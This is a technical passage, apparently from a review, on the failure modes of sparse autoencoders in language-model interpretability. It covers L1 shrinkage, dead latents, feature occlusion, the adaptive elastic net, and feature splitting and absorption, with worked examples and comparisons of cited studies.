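Chaudhry and colleagues studied Pythia-70M again in 2026, using dictionaries of 4,096 latents. In layer 3, plain L1 autoencoders lost up to about 25% of the activations' magnitude when roughly 22 latents were active per token. Wright and Sharkey's autoencoder for their third layer had about twice as many active latents, and its reconstructions were 15% too small in magnitude. The two studies prepared their data differently, but the comparison fits the finding that a stronger penalty causes more shrinkage.

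Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the severe losses to correlated features. When many dictionary columns point in similar directions, an input that contains one feature also partly activates the latents for other features. Turning off these extra latents requires a large penalty, which also shrinks the activations of the latents that should be active.

They also report a shrinkage score of 0.954 for a TopK autoencoder with 128 active latents, where 1 means no loss of magnitude. TopK has no L1 penalty, but ordinary reconstruction error could account for all of this shrinkage. The autoencoder explained 90.4% of the variance in its inputs, and an unbiased reconstruction of that quality would have about 95% of the input's length if the inputs averaged zero.

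Researchers have published few measurements of L1 shrinkage on larger models since 2025, partly because many have stopped using the penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues compare TopK only with their own method in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage. Measuring shrinkage has nevertheless become routine. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), for example, lists the length ratio and the relative reconstruction bias among its standard metrics.

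### Later uses of the scale factors

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used the repair to study circuits in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a chain of latents in successive layers that together produce some behavior, such as tracking whether a token is inside brackets. They trained L1 autoencoders with 24,576 latents and removed latents that activated extremely rarely or never strongly. They then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder and scale factors on reconstruction error alone. This retraining could also repair damage from removing the latents.

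Accurate activation strengths matter for this kind of analysis because researchers calculate how much one latent contributes to another by multiplying the first latent's activation by a fixed weight. If the activation is 26% too low, so is the calculated contribution. The missing part becomes reconstruction error, which Ge and colleagues leave out of their circuits because they cannot interpret it.

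In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) adapted the scale factors to detect a more serious consequence of shrinkage. They studied crosscoders, which are autoencoders that reconstruct the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one activation but two decoder columns, one for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to find out what a model learned when its developers turned it into a chat assistant. If a latent's column for the original, or base, model has zero length, the latent appears to represent something only the chat model has.

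The L1 penalty can make a feature shared by two models look unique to one of them. In a crosscoder, the penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder columns, one for each model, so it reduces the latent's contribution to each model separately. Suppose that a feature contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. If the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each, the chat contribution falls to 1.5 and the base contribution disappears, so the latent looks unique to the chat model.

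To find these cases, Minder and colleagues calculated what multiple of each latent's contribution to the chat model best fitted the base model's reconstruction error. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model's error. A ratio near zero means that the crosscoder's error on the base model contains little or none of the feature.

Researchers trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 100 active latents per input. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared unique to the chat model, with ratios of up to about 0.5. The other crosscoder used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest activations across a batch of inputs, and its ratios were close to zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites these results as its reason for choosing BatchTopK over L1.

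Some of the L1 crosscoder's apparently unique latents had a different problem, which was that the crosscoder represented the same concept in the base model with other latents. Most of the 3,176 latents had at least one of the two problems, so anyone who relied on column lengths would have concluded that chat training had introduced many concepts that the base model already had.

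## Weak features that disappear and latents that never fire

An autoencoder can miss a feature for three reasons. The feature may be weaker than the cutoff of cd/2 derived above, in which case leaving it out gives the lowest loss. A stronger feature in the same activations may crowd it out. Or the latent that should represent it may have died, meaning it no longer activates on any input. Lowering the penalty brings back a feature that was below the cutoff, but it does not revive a dead latent, and it did not help in the best-documented case of crowding out.

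### Feature occlusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the repeated subject. One of the attention heads that copy the right name computes a 64-dimensional vector, called a query, that determines which earlier words it reads from. The query contains information about both names. Removing the information about either name changed the model's preference for the right name by about 0.5, on a log-probability scale where the average preference was about 3.3.

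Makelov and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders on these queries, using sentences built from 216 names. They counted a name as found if some latent matched it with an F1 score of at least 0.5. This score is high only if the latent activates on most sentences with that name in that role and on few others. The 2025 version of the paper gives the results for dictionaries of 1,024 to 8,192 latents:

| L1 coefficient | Indirect-object names found | Subject names found |
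|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 81–85% | 5–10% |
| 0.2 | 38–63% | 1–6% |
| 0.04 | 4–54% | 0% |

Even the smallest dictionary had more than twice as many latents as there were names to represent in both roles. Makelov and colleagues call this failure feature occlusion.

With a weaker penalty, the autoencoders found fewer of the subject names. They should have found more if the names were missing only because they were below the cutoff. This is not conclusive evidence against that explanation, because the weaker penalty also made the latents for indirect objects worse. With less pressure toward sparsity, a latent may activate on too many names to match any one of them.

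A second experiment gives better evidence. Makelov and colleagues estimated a vector for each name in each role by averaging the queries of all sentences with that name in that role, then subtracting the overall average. The indirect-object vectors were only slightly longer than the subject vectors. To test whether this difference mattered, they subtracted a fraction of the indirect object's vector from every query and trained new autoencoders on the result. As the fraction rose from zero to one, the autoencoders found fewer indirect-object names and more subject names. The subtraction left the subject vectors unchanged, so the stronger indirect-object features had apparently kept the earlier autoencoders from finding some of the subject names.

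Interference is one possible reason. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.125, positive or negative. Suppose the indirect object has strength 1.2 and the subject has strength 1. The encoder row for the subject then receives a signal of 1 with typical interference of 0.15 from the indirect object, while the row for the indirect object receives a signal of 1.2 with typical interference of 0.125 from the subject. The weaker feature is therefore somewhat harder to detect precisely.

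Makelov and colleagues also built a toy model to test whether a difference in length alone could cause occlusion. Each input was the sum of one vector from a stronger group and one from a weaker group. The directions were random, and the average lengths matched those in the real head. At a strict F1 threshold of 0.9, the autoencoders easily found a latent for each strong feature but had more trouble with the weak ones. At lower thresholds the gap narrowed and eventually disappeared. In the real head the gap was large even at 0.5, so the difference in length is probably not the whole cause.

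### How a latent dies

While a latent is active, the L1 penalty pushes its activation down at a constant rate, and the reconstruction error pushes it up if the latent is useful. Early in training, it may not be useful yet. Suppose that c = 0.002 and d = 512, as before, and that a latent's decoder column has a cosine of 0.3 with a feature of strength 1. Raising the activation slightly above zero reduces the error at a rate of 2 × 0.3/512, or about 0.0012, but increases the penalty at a rate of 0.002. Training therefore lowers the activation, even though the feature is well above the cutoff of 0.512 and a latent pointing in the right direction would stay active. Training also turns the column toward the feature, so whether the latent survives depends on which change happens faster.

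If a latent's input to ReLU becomes negative on every example, the latent stops learning. The gradient for its encoder row and bias includes the slope of ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, and the gradient for its decoder column includes the activation, which is also zero. Training therefore can't reactivate the latent, even though the penalty no longer pushes it down. Chaudhry and colleagues call this feature starvation.

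A dead latent can still recover indirectly. Many autoencoders subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding it, so a change in this bias during training can make the latent's input positive again. When Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) froze the bias in an experiment on synthetic data, the latents with negative inputs never recovered (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*).

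Researchers first dealt with dead latents by reviving them. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically resets dead latents to point toward inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients, introduced in January 2024, compute a reconstruction from the dead latents alone so that these latents receive a gradient. Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

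Methods for reducing the number of dead latents have had mixed results. Makelov and colleagues resampled dead latents in autoencoders of 8,192 latents trained on ordinary web text. By the end of training, 20% to 90% of the latents, depending on the autoencoder, still activated less than once per million tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents were harder to control in preliminary trials with L1. Its main experiments used TopK with an auxiliary loss, which took much longer to reduce the number of dead latents when fewer latents could be active at once.

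### Unstable codes

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that revival methods don't address the reason latents die. They attribute it to the instability described earlier, in which overlapping decoder columns make the best L1 activations too sensitive to the input.

Two columns with a cosine of 0.99 are about 8 degrees apart. If an input of length 2 points along the first and the shortfall is 0.512, the best activations are 1.488 and 0. If the input turns to point along the second, they become 0 and 1.488. The input has moved by only 0.28, but the activation vector has moved by 2.1, more than seven times as far.

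To measure this sensitivity, Chaudhry and colleagues use the Hoffman constant, which limits how far the best activations can move for a given change in the input. For a particular set of active latents, it grows roughly in proportion to

H ∼ ‖D_offᵀ D_on‖ / λ_min(D_onᵀ D_on)

D_on contains the columns of the active latents, and D_off contains the rest. The numerator measures how much inactive columns overlap with active ones, and is large if a small change in the input could switch on another latent. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of G, the matrix of dot products between active columns. If there are two active columns with a cosine similarity of 0.5, this eigenvalue is 0.5. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, it falls to 0.01, which makes H fifty times larger if the numerator stays the same.

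A one-layer encoder can follow such steep changes only if its weights are large. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights moderate, so the encoder cannot follow them. Instead, it pushes the inputs of the unstable latents below zero, so those latents stop firing.

The theory does not establish this last step, because the theorems describe the best activations for a fixed dictionary and do not cover the training of the encoder. When there is a single best solution, the best activations also change continuously, though steeply, rather than discontinuously as Chaudhry and colleagues describe. In the two-column example, encoder rows about seven times as long as the decoder columns would separate the latents, and training might well reach that length.

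The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues mentioned earlier supports the weaker claim that a one-layer encoder must make errors. The encoder computes its ReLU inputs with a linear map of the activation vector, so they can vary in only as many dimensions as that vector has, while the true feature strengths can vary in more. But an encoder can make errors without killing latents, for example by misjudging strengths or activating the wrong latents.

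### The adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues propose a new training loss that combines two methods from regression. The adaptive lasso starts with a rough estimate of each variable's weight, then penalizes variables with small estimates more heavily. This removes weak variables while barely shrinking strong ones. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights to the L1 penalty, which stabilizes the solution when variables overlap. The combined loss is

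loss = ½‖x − y‖² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) + λ₂(f₁² + f₂² + …)

The last sum, the L2 term, effectively adds 2λ₂ to every eigenvalue of G, so the smallest can no longer approach zero. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, for fixed penalty weights, the best activations then move at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as far as the input. With λ₂ = 0.005, this limit is 5. Without the L2 term, the activations of two latents with a cosine of 0.99 can move ten times as far as the input in the worst direction. However, the L2 term also shrinks strong activations and tends to spread activity across similar latents, so a large λ₂ would make the code less sparse.

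The weights w₁, w₂ and so on come from the adaptive lasso. A preliminary estimate for every input would be too slow for a language model, so the method keeps a running average m of each latent's activation, counting zeros. It compares this with m_ref, the average among the most active latents (the top 5% in the Llama experiments):

w = (m_ref / m)^a

Chaudhry and colleagues keep the weights between 0.01 and 10. With a = 0.5, the value they used on Llama, a latent whose average activation equals the reference has a weight of 1. The weight is 5 when the average activation is a twenty-fifth of the reference, and it reaches the maximum of 10 at a hundredth.

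These weights could kill latents early in training. A latent that starts in a poor direction has a low average activation, which raises its penalty and lowers its activation further. The method therefore uses a warmup period. On Pythia-70M, it kept every weight at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps, then moved each one gradually to its adaptive value over the next 2,000.

The adaptive weights and the L2 term both seem to matter. On Pythia-70M, many runs with adaptive weights but no L2 term collapsed to degenerate solutions. The ordinary elastic net, with equal weights, left more than 200 latents active per token.

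### Results against TopK

Chaudhry and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. They gave all the feature directions a large shared component, so that any two had a cosine of about 0.9. Each input contained 16 features with strengths between 1 and 3. They then trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072. The main comparison was with TopK:

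| Data | Active latents (approx.) | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
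| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The adaptive elastic net had fewer dead latents in every comparison except the sparsest one on Pythia, but it reconstructed the activations of both language models less accurately. The loss of accuracy was greatest on Llama with about 32 active latents, where the adaptive elastic net had many more live latents but explained only a fifth of the variance.

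The method did not eliminate shrinkage either. On Pythia with 128 active latents, its reconstructions kept 87.6% of the activations' magnitude, compared with 95.4% for TopK. By the rough estimate used for TopK above, an unbiased reconstruction that explained 85.4% of the variance would have kept about 92%.

None of the autoencoders used resampling, ghost gradients or an auxiliary loss. This makes the effect of the new loss easier to see, but researchers normally train TopK with an auxiliary loss, so the comparison probably exaggerates the new loss's practical advantage. Latents died in the TopK autoencoders too, so dead latents are not specific to L1.

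### Overlapping features or off-center activations

Simon and colleagues instead attribute many dead latents to activations that are not centered on zero. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight for that dimension is 0.01 starts with an input of about 10 and activates on everything. With a weight of −0.01, it starts at about −10 and never activates, so it is dead before training begins.

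The severity depends on r, the length of the average activation vector divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For a ReLU autoencoder tested on 100,000 inputs, Simon and colleagues derive that the share of latents dead at the start is about

Φ(−4.26 / r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As r grows, this share approaches one half. For a TopK autoencoder with n latents, it approaches 1 − k/n, because the same k latents win on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, r predicted the share of dead latents well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

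This account closely fits the synthetic results of Chaudhry and colleagues. The synthetic features shared a direction and had only positive strengths, so the inputs were far from centered (r was about 9). For TopK with 1,024 latents, the limit is 98.4% dead latents at k = 16 and 96.9% at k = 32, and the measured values were 97.7% and 96.5%. For a ReLU autoencoder, the formula gives about 32% dead latents at this value of r, with a limit of 50%. The adaptive elastic net, which uses ReLU, had 41% at both sparsity levels.

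The shared direction causes both the overlap and the off-center average, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Subtracting the average activation before training would help separate them. Simon and colleagues found that this subtraction reduced dead latents at the start of training from 83% to almost none in the protein model ESM3. They also trained TopK autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, but they did not try Llama 3.1 8B.

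Centering does not remove every cause of dead latents. Simon and colleagues found that a strong sparsity penalty can still kill latents during training even if none are dead at the start, as in the example with a poorly aligned column.

### Rare features

The adaptive weights also create a problem, because a latent's average activation depends on both how often it is active and how strongly. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and occurs in a tenth of tokens, while another has strength 10 but occurs in one token in 10,000. If each has an accurate latent, the latents' average activations are 0.1 and 0.001. With a reference of 0.1 and a = 0.5, the common feature has a weight of 1 and the rare one has a weight of 10.

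If a weight of 1 subtracts 0.512 from an activation, a weight of 10 subtracts 5.12. If we ignore the small effect of the L2 term, the rare feature's activation falls from 10 to 4.88, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty would leave it at 9.488. An equally rare feature of strength 5 falls to zero. An ordinary L1 penalty shrinks rare and common features equally when they do not interfere, so the adaptive version could be worse in this respect.

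To prove that the method finds the true features, Chaudhry and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each true feature's average strength over all inputs is above some fixed positive value. They consider this mild because a feature with a tiny activation could hardly affect the language model. That may be true of a feature that is weak whenever it occurs, but a strong feature can also have a tiny average if it is rare. They also point out that the running average covers tens of millions of tokens, so it does not wrongly decay to zero between occurrences. Averaging over more tokens makes the estimate more accurate, but a rare feature's true average is still small.

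Chaudhry and colleagues' formula penalizes frequently active latents less and underused ones more. They explain their results by describing the reverse, which would help rare features. Activity was still more evenly distributed than under TopK. On Pythia with 128 active latents, the most active tenth of the dictionary accounted for 48% of the activity, compared with 86% for TopK. The L2 term may be responsible, since it favors sharing activity among similar latents.

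More even use of the dictionary does not show that the method recovers rare features. The synthetic data cannot test this, because every feature was equally likely and appeared in about 1.6% of inputs. A direct test would include strong features that occur in at most one in 10,000 inputs and check whether the dictionary contains their directions.

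## Why the L1 penalty rewards extra features

Besides leaving features too weak or missing, the L1 penalty can lead to surplus features, which are latents beyond the number of features in the data. The penalty applies to the total activation on each input, not the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary often allows a lower total.

### The cheapest way to reproduce an input

The calculations are simpler if the penalty is small. By the earlier formula, the lowest loss for a single feature of strength g is cg − c²d/4. When c is small, the second term is negligible, so the loss is about c times the activation needed for an exact reconstruction. Similarly, if a dictionary of several features can reproduce every input exactly, its loss is roughly c times the smallest sum of activations that reproduces each input, averaged over inputs.

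Because every decoder column has length 1, the L1 penalty for reconstructing an input can't be less than the input's length, just as a route made of straight segments can't be shorter than the direct line. The two are equal when a column points in the same direction as the input. The ideal dictionary for the L1 penalty would therefore have a column for every input direction.

Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, proved that when nothing limits the size of the dictionary and the activations can be chosen freely for each input, an optimal dictionary is a copy of the dataset, and each data point activates only its own column. Such a dictionary is perfectly sparse but useless for interpretation, because it contains nothing that different inputs share. Bach and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, on the L2 norm of each latent's activations across the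 dataset, which favors reusing latents.

Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than their training sets have examples, so in practice it matters which extra decoder columns lower the loss enough to justify using a latent.

### Duplicates

Suppose two latents have identical decoder columns along a feature of strength a. One can have activation a while the other is off, or each can have a/2. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty are the same in both cases. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove the equivalent result for regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. If two variables are identical, the lasso has no unique solution, and any division of the weight between them is equally good.

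The L1 penalty therefore neither encourages nor discourages copies. If two latents start training near the same feature, both can stay there. A penalty on squared activations, like the L2 term in the adaptive elastic net, would reward copying, because two latents at a/2 contribute a²/2 instead of the a² from a single latent at a.

Splitting a feature between latents leaves the L1 penalty unchanged only if their columns are exact copies. If two columns lie on either side of the feature, each with a cosine of 0.8 to it, their sideways components can cancel, but each latent needs an activation of 0.625a, for a total of 1.25a instead of a. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this difference can matter in practice. Without a penalty on activation strength, a TopK autoencoder can represent the main direction of variation in the activations with one aligned latent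 or several partly aligned ones, and different training runs reach different solutions. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the average overlap between the 50 most important latents of different runs from 6.4% to 94.9%.

### Combinations

Now take two perpendicular features, A and B, each of strength 1. A third of the inputs contain only A, a third contain only B, and a third contain both. A dictionary with one latent per feature can reproduce all of them. Adding a third latent, with a column halfway between A and B, lowers the cost of the inputs that contain both:

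| Input | Cost with two latents | Cost with three latents |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1.414 |
| Average | 1.333 | 1.138 |

The combined input is the diagonal of a square with sides of 1, so its length is √2. The third latent is a composed latent, which represents two or more features occurring together. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

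Unlike duplication, this incentive raises the number of latents, because A and B still need their own latents for inputs where only one of them occurs. If A and B always occurred together, a single composed latent could replace both and the dictionary would shrink. The data would then contain no evidence that they were separate features.

*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) makes this argument about sparse autoencoders and points out that it depends on the encoder. The composed latent lowers the L1 penalty only if the latents for A and B turn off when it turns on. A ReLU encoder can do this in the example. With A and B as the two axes, the latent for A needs the row (1, −1), the latent for B needs (−1, 1), and the composed latent needs (√2, √2) with a bias of −√2. The negative weights turn off the latents for A and B when both features are present, and the bias keeps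 the composed latent off when only one is.

A composed latent reduces the L1 penalty more when more features occur together. If k perpendicular features of strength 1 are present, the penalty is k with separate latents and √k with one composed latent. This is a reduction of 29% for two features, 50% for four and 67% for nine.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The L1 penalty can reward latents for these combinations even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a language model represents 100 words and ten topics, and every input contains one word and one topic, chosen independently. The L1 penalty on every input is 2 for a dictionary of 110 latents, one for each word and each topic, but only √2 for a dictionary of 1,000 latents, one for each word in each topic.

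Till used this reasoning to question what feature splitting reveals about language models. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in their dictionary of 512 latents. In a dictionary of 16,384, they found separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that larger dictionaries came closer to the finely divided features the model uses. But the model might have only a feature for "the" and one for each topic, and the larger dictionary might store more of their combinations. Both explanations predict that latents become narrower as the dictionary grows, so splitting alone is not evidence for one over the other.

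### Hierarchies and absorption

Some features occur only alongside another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, but so do many other tokens. Suppose the general feature "starts with S" and the specific feature "short" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. This is the same as the combination example, except that no input contains only B.

With one latent for each feature, the token "short" incurs an L1 penalty of 2. If the specific latent's column instead points halfway between the two features, that latent can reproduce the token alone with a penalty of √2. It does not have to represent the "short" feature separately from the "starts with S" feature, because "short" never occurs without it. The general latent still activates on other words that start with S but not on "short". This is called feature absorption, and it follows directly from minimizing the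 loss.

Absorption need not increase the number of latents. There are two before and two after, but neither matches a feature afterward. The general latent looks like a detector for the letter S but has an exception a researcher would not expect, and the specific latent also contains part of the general feature.

*A is for Absorption* proves that the incentive also exists for partial absorption. Let δ be the amount of the general feature that the specific latent has absorbed, from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the general latent's activation is 1 − δ and the specific latent's is 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the sum of the activations falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ increases.

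That proof lets the specific latent's column grow longer as it absorbs more. If the column is held at length 1, as in most L1 autoencoders, the specific latent's activation has to rise to compensate, and the cost is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.618 at δ = 0.5 and 1.414 at δ = 1. It falls by less than in the published proof, but it still falls as δ increases, so the proof's conclusion holds.

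Absorption may be only partial if the features vary in strength. Whenever the specific latent activates, it adds a fixed proportion of the general feature. The general latent can make up a shortfall, but it cannot subtract an excess because activations are never negative. In a toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* where the general feature's strength varied, the specific latent absorbed about 0.78 of it. The general latent activated at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and turned off when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

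### Continuous features

Some properties, such as the day of the year, vary continuously and may not correspond to a fixed set of directions. Suppose a model represents such a property as a point on a circle of radius 1, with every position equally likely, and an autoencoder has n evenly spaced columns in the plane of that circle.

A point that lies exactly on a column costs 1. The cheapest way to reproduce any other point is to combine the two nearest columns, which are separated by an angle of 2π/n. If the point is at an angle φ from the line midway between them, the cost is cos φ / cos(π/n). The average over all points is

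average cost = tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 1.013 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

Adding latents always lowers the L1 penalty, so no number of latents minimizes it. But the gains soon become small, because the penalty's excess over 1 falls by about three-quarters each time the number of latents doubles.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 autoencoders on such a circle and found the same pattern, with slight improvements up to dozens of latents. They worry that an autoencoder might cover a common continuous feature with more and more latents instead of learning rarer features.

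One model treats training a sparse autoencoder as allocating latents among features. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a continuous feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is less than α, the share of latents that represent a new feature falls toward zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

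The formula for the circle suggests that this case is fairly safe, because the excess loss falls roughly as 1/n², so β = 2, which is above the α = 0.5 used in the simulation. Features with more dimensions are a greater risk. On a surface with D dimensions, the spacing between n columns shrinks only as n^(−1/D), so the excess loss should fall roughly as n^(−2/D). With α = 0.5, β would be below α when D is greater than 4. Michaud and colleagues do not know the values of α and β for real language models, so they leave open whether the problem occurs there.

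### What limits these incentives

A dictionary of fixed size cannot include every useful combination. Till considers an autoencoder with three latents, trained on data with two common features, A and B, and a rare feature, C. The third latent can represent either C or the combination of A and B. Suppose that all three features have strength 2, with c = 0.002 and d = 512 as before. After accounting for shrinkage, a latent for C reduces the loss by 0.0043 whenever C occurs, and a latent for the combination reduces it by 0.0018 whenever A and B occur together. The combination is therefore the better choice only if A and B occur together at least 2.4 times as often as C occurs.

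With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the pair would have to be about 32 times as common. A weaker penalty reduces the benefit of composed latents, but it also reduces the pressure toward sparsity that makes latents interpretable. Till doubts that any penalty strength avoids both problems.

Most combinations are also rare. Three independent features that each appear in 5% of inputs occur together in only one input in 8,000, so composed latents are most useful for features that are common or tend to occur together. A larger dictionary has room for both C and the composed latent, but also for less common combinations.

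Variation in strength is a further obstacle, because a real encoder has one layer. If A and B have strengths a and b, the ideal activation for the composed latent is √2 times the smaller of the two, which a single ReLU unit can't compute. The encoder given above works when both strengths are 1, but when both are 1.5, its activation is 2.83 instead of 2.12. It also activates the composed latent when A occurs alone at strength 1.5.

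The same problem affects the circle. A latent needs a negative bias to activate only near its own direction, but the right bias depends on the input's length. A comment on Till's post made this point in the discussion of unlimited dictionaries. This dependence may explain why Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders stopped covering the surface with ever more latents when input lengths varied between 0.5 and 2. They consider this their most important observation, since real features may vary in the same way.

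Absorption is less sensitive to feature strength. If the general latent's encoder row is the general feature's direction minus the specific feature's direction, the activations are exactly right whenever the general feature is at least as strong as the specific one.

Finally, gradient descent has to find these solutions. Suppose that the latents for A and B are already trained. When both features are present, shrinkage leaves an error of cd/2 along each direction. A new latent whose column has cosines u and v with A and B can reduce the loss only if

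u + v > 1

A column halfway between A and B has a sum of 1.414, so it is useful immediately. An exact copy of A has a sum of 1, so it is again neutral. But a random column in 512 dimensions typically has cosines of about 0.04, positive or negative, so the penalty pushes its activation down, as with the poorly aligned latent described earlier. Absorption avoids this barrier because it uses existing latents and lowers the loss from the first small step.

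### Counting active latents instead

Some of these incentives arise with any method that encourages sparsity, not just L1. The table compares the L1 penalty with the average number of active latents, assuming exact reconstruction and fixed strengths of 1. The hierarchy row covers only inputs with both features.

| Change | Latents in dictionary | L1 cost | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a feature between two copies | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
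| Adding a composed latent | 2 → 3 | 1.333 → 1.138 | 1.333 → 1 |
| Absorbing the general feature | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1.414 | 2 → 1 |
| Covering a circle more finely | 4 → 8 | 1.273 → 1.055 | 2 → 2 |

Penalizing the number of active features (L0) discourages two copies from being active together, but not copies that are active on different inputs. It still rewards features for combinations and hierarchies, and the proportional saving is even larger than under L1. *Tree SAE* notes that composed latents can match the reconstruction of separate ones with a lower L0, and *C²R* (2026) proves that both L1 and TopK favor splitting and absorption when reconstruction is equally good. The post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* predicts absorption in every common architecture for the same reason.

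A penalty on the number of active latents rewards a composed latent only if its features occur in nearly fixed proportions. If A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, the composed latent can supply all of B and half of A, and A's own latent supplies the other half. This lowers the L1 penalty from 3 to 2.414 but still leaves two latents active. Partial absorption also leaves both latents active, so only full absorption lowers the count.

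Reconstructing almost any point on the circle exactly takes two active latents, however many the dictionary contains, so adding latents does not lower the count. Adding latents still helps if only one may be active at a time, because going from four to eight reduces the average squared error from 0.18 to 0.05.

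## Evidence that trained autoencoders learn too many features

In April 2024, Lee Sharkey published a research agenda that listed several faults of sparse autoencoders, including that an L1 penalty makes them learn too many features. On toy data, they learn more latents than there are true features. Sharkey considered this a fault because each unnecessary latent lengthens the description of the language model. He suggested a different penalty and announced a post with Wright on the subject.

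The agenda did not give the number of true features in the toy data or the number of surplus latents, and Wright and Sharkey do not appear to have published the results since. The closest follow-up is a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who credit Wright with the first experiments on the new penalty. They tested the penalty on models of chess and Othello, but nobody has a complete list of those models' features, so the study can't be used to count surplus latents. Because Sharkey's claim is a one-sentence summary of unpublished work, the case for surplus features has to rest on other experiments.

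### Toy data with 512 known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described a suitable design in 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each input by adding about five of them, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained L1 autoencoders with many penalty strengths and dictionary sizes, and scored each dictionary by its cosine similarity to the true features.

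With 512 latents, the autoencoders recovered the features when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times too large did almost as well. But surplus latents don't affect the recovery score, so a dictionary of 4,096 latents could score well even if 3,584 of them were duplicates, fragments or combinations of features.

The number of dead latents is more informative. Almost none died when the dictionary had 512 latents or fewer, but some did when it was too large or the penalty was too strong. Training therefore removed some of the surplus latents, but the researchers did not report how many stayed alive.

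The penalty also became weaker as the dictionary grew, because the loss averaged the L1 term over all latents instead of summing it. With a coefficient of a, the shrinkage formula gives a shortfall of a/4 for 512 latents but only a/32 for 4,096. This would at least partly explain why they also found that larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients. Surplus latents in a large dictionary could therefore result from a weak penalty, so a fair count would have to hold the penalty per latent fixed.

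In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge describe a harder version from early 2023, with 512 features in 64 dimensions. They again reported recovery, dead latents and the similarity between dictionaries, but not the number of surplus latents. They also trained autoencoders on a tiny language model and tried to label 31 latents chosen at random. Three of these involved scores. One responded to "score" and "upvotes", another to scores of zero or the word "my", and a third to scientific and musical scores. This could be an early sign of splitting, or the model might distinguish these meanings itself.

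### Combinations in place of the original features

Other researchers used a very small model to test Till's argument that L1 rewards latents for combinations of features. They used four features, which can be thought of as two shapes and two colors, and each input contained one shape and one color. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, placing the shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the colors at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained L1 autoencoders on these two-dimensional vectors.

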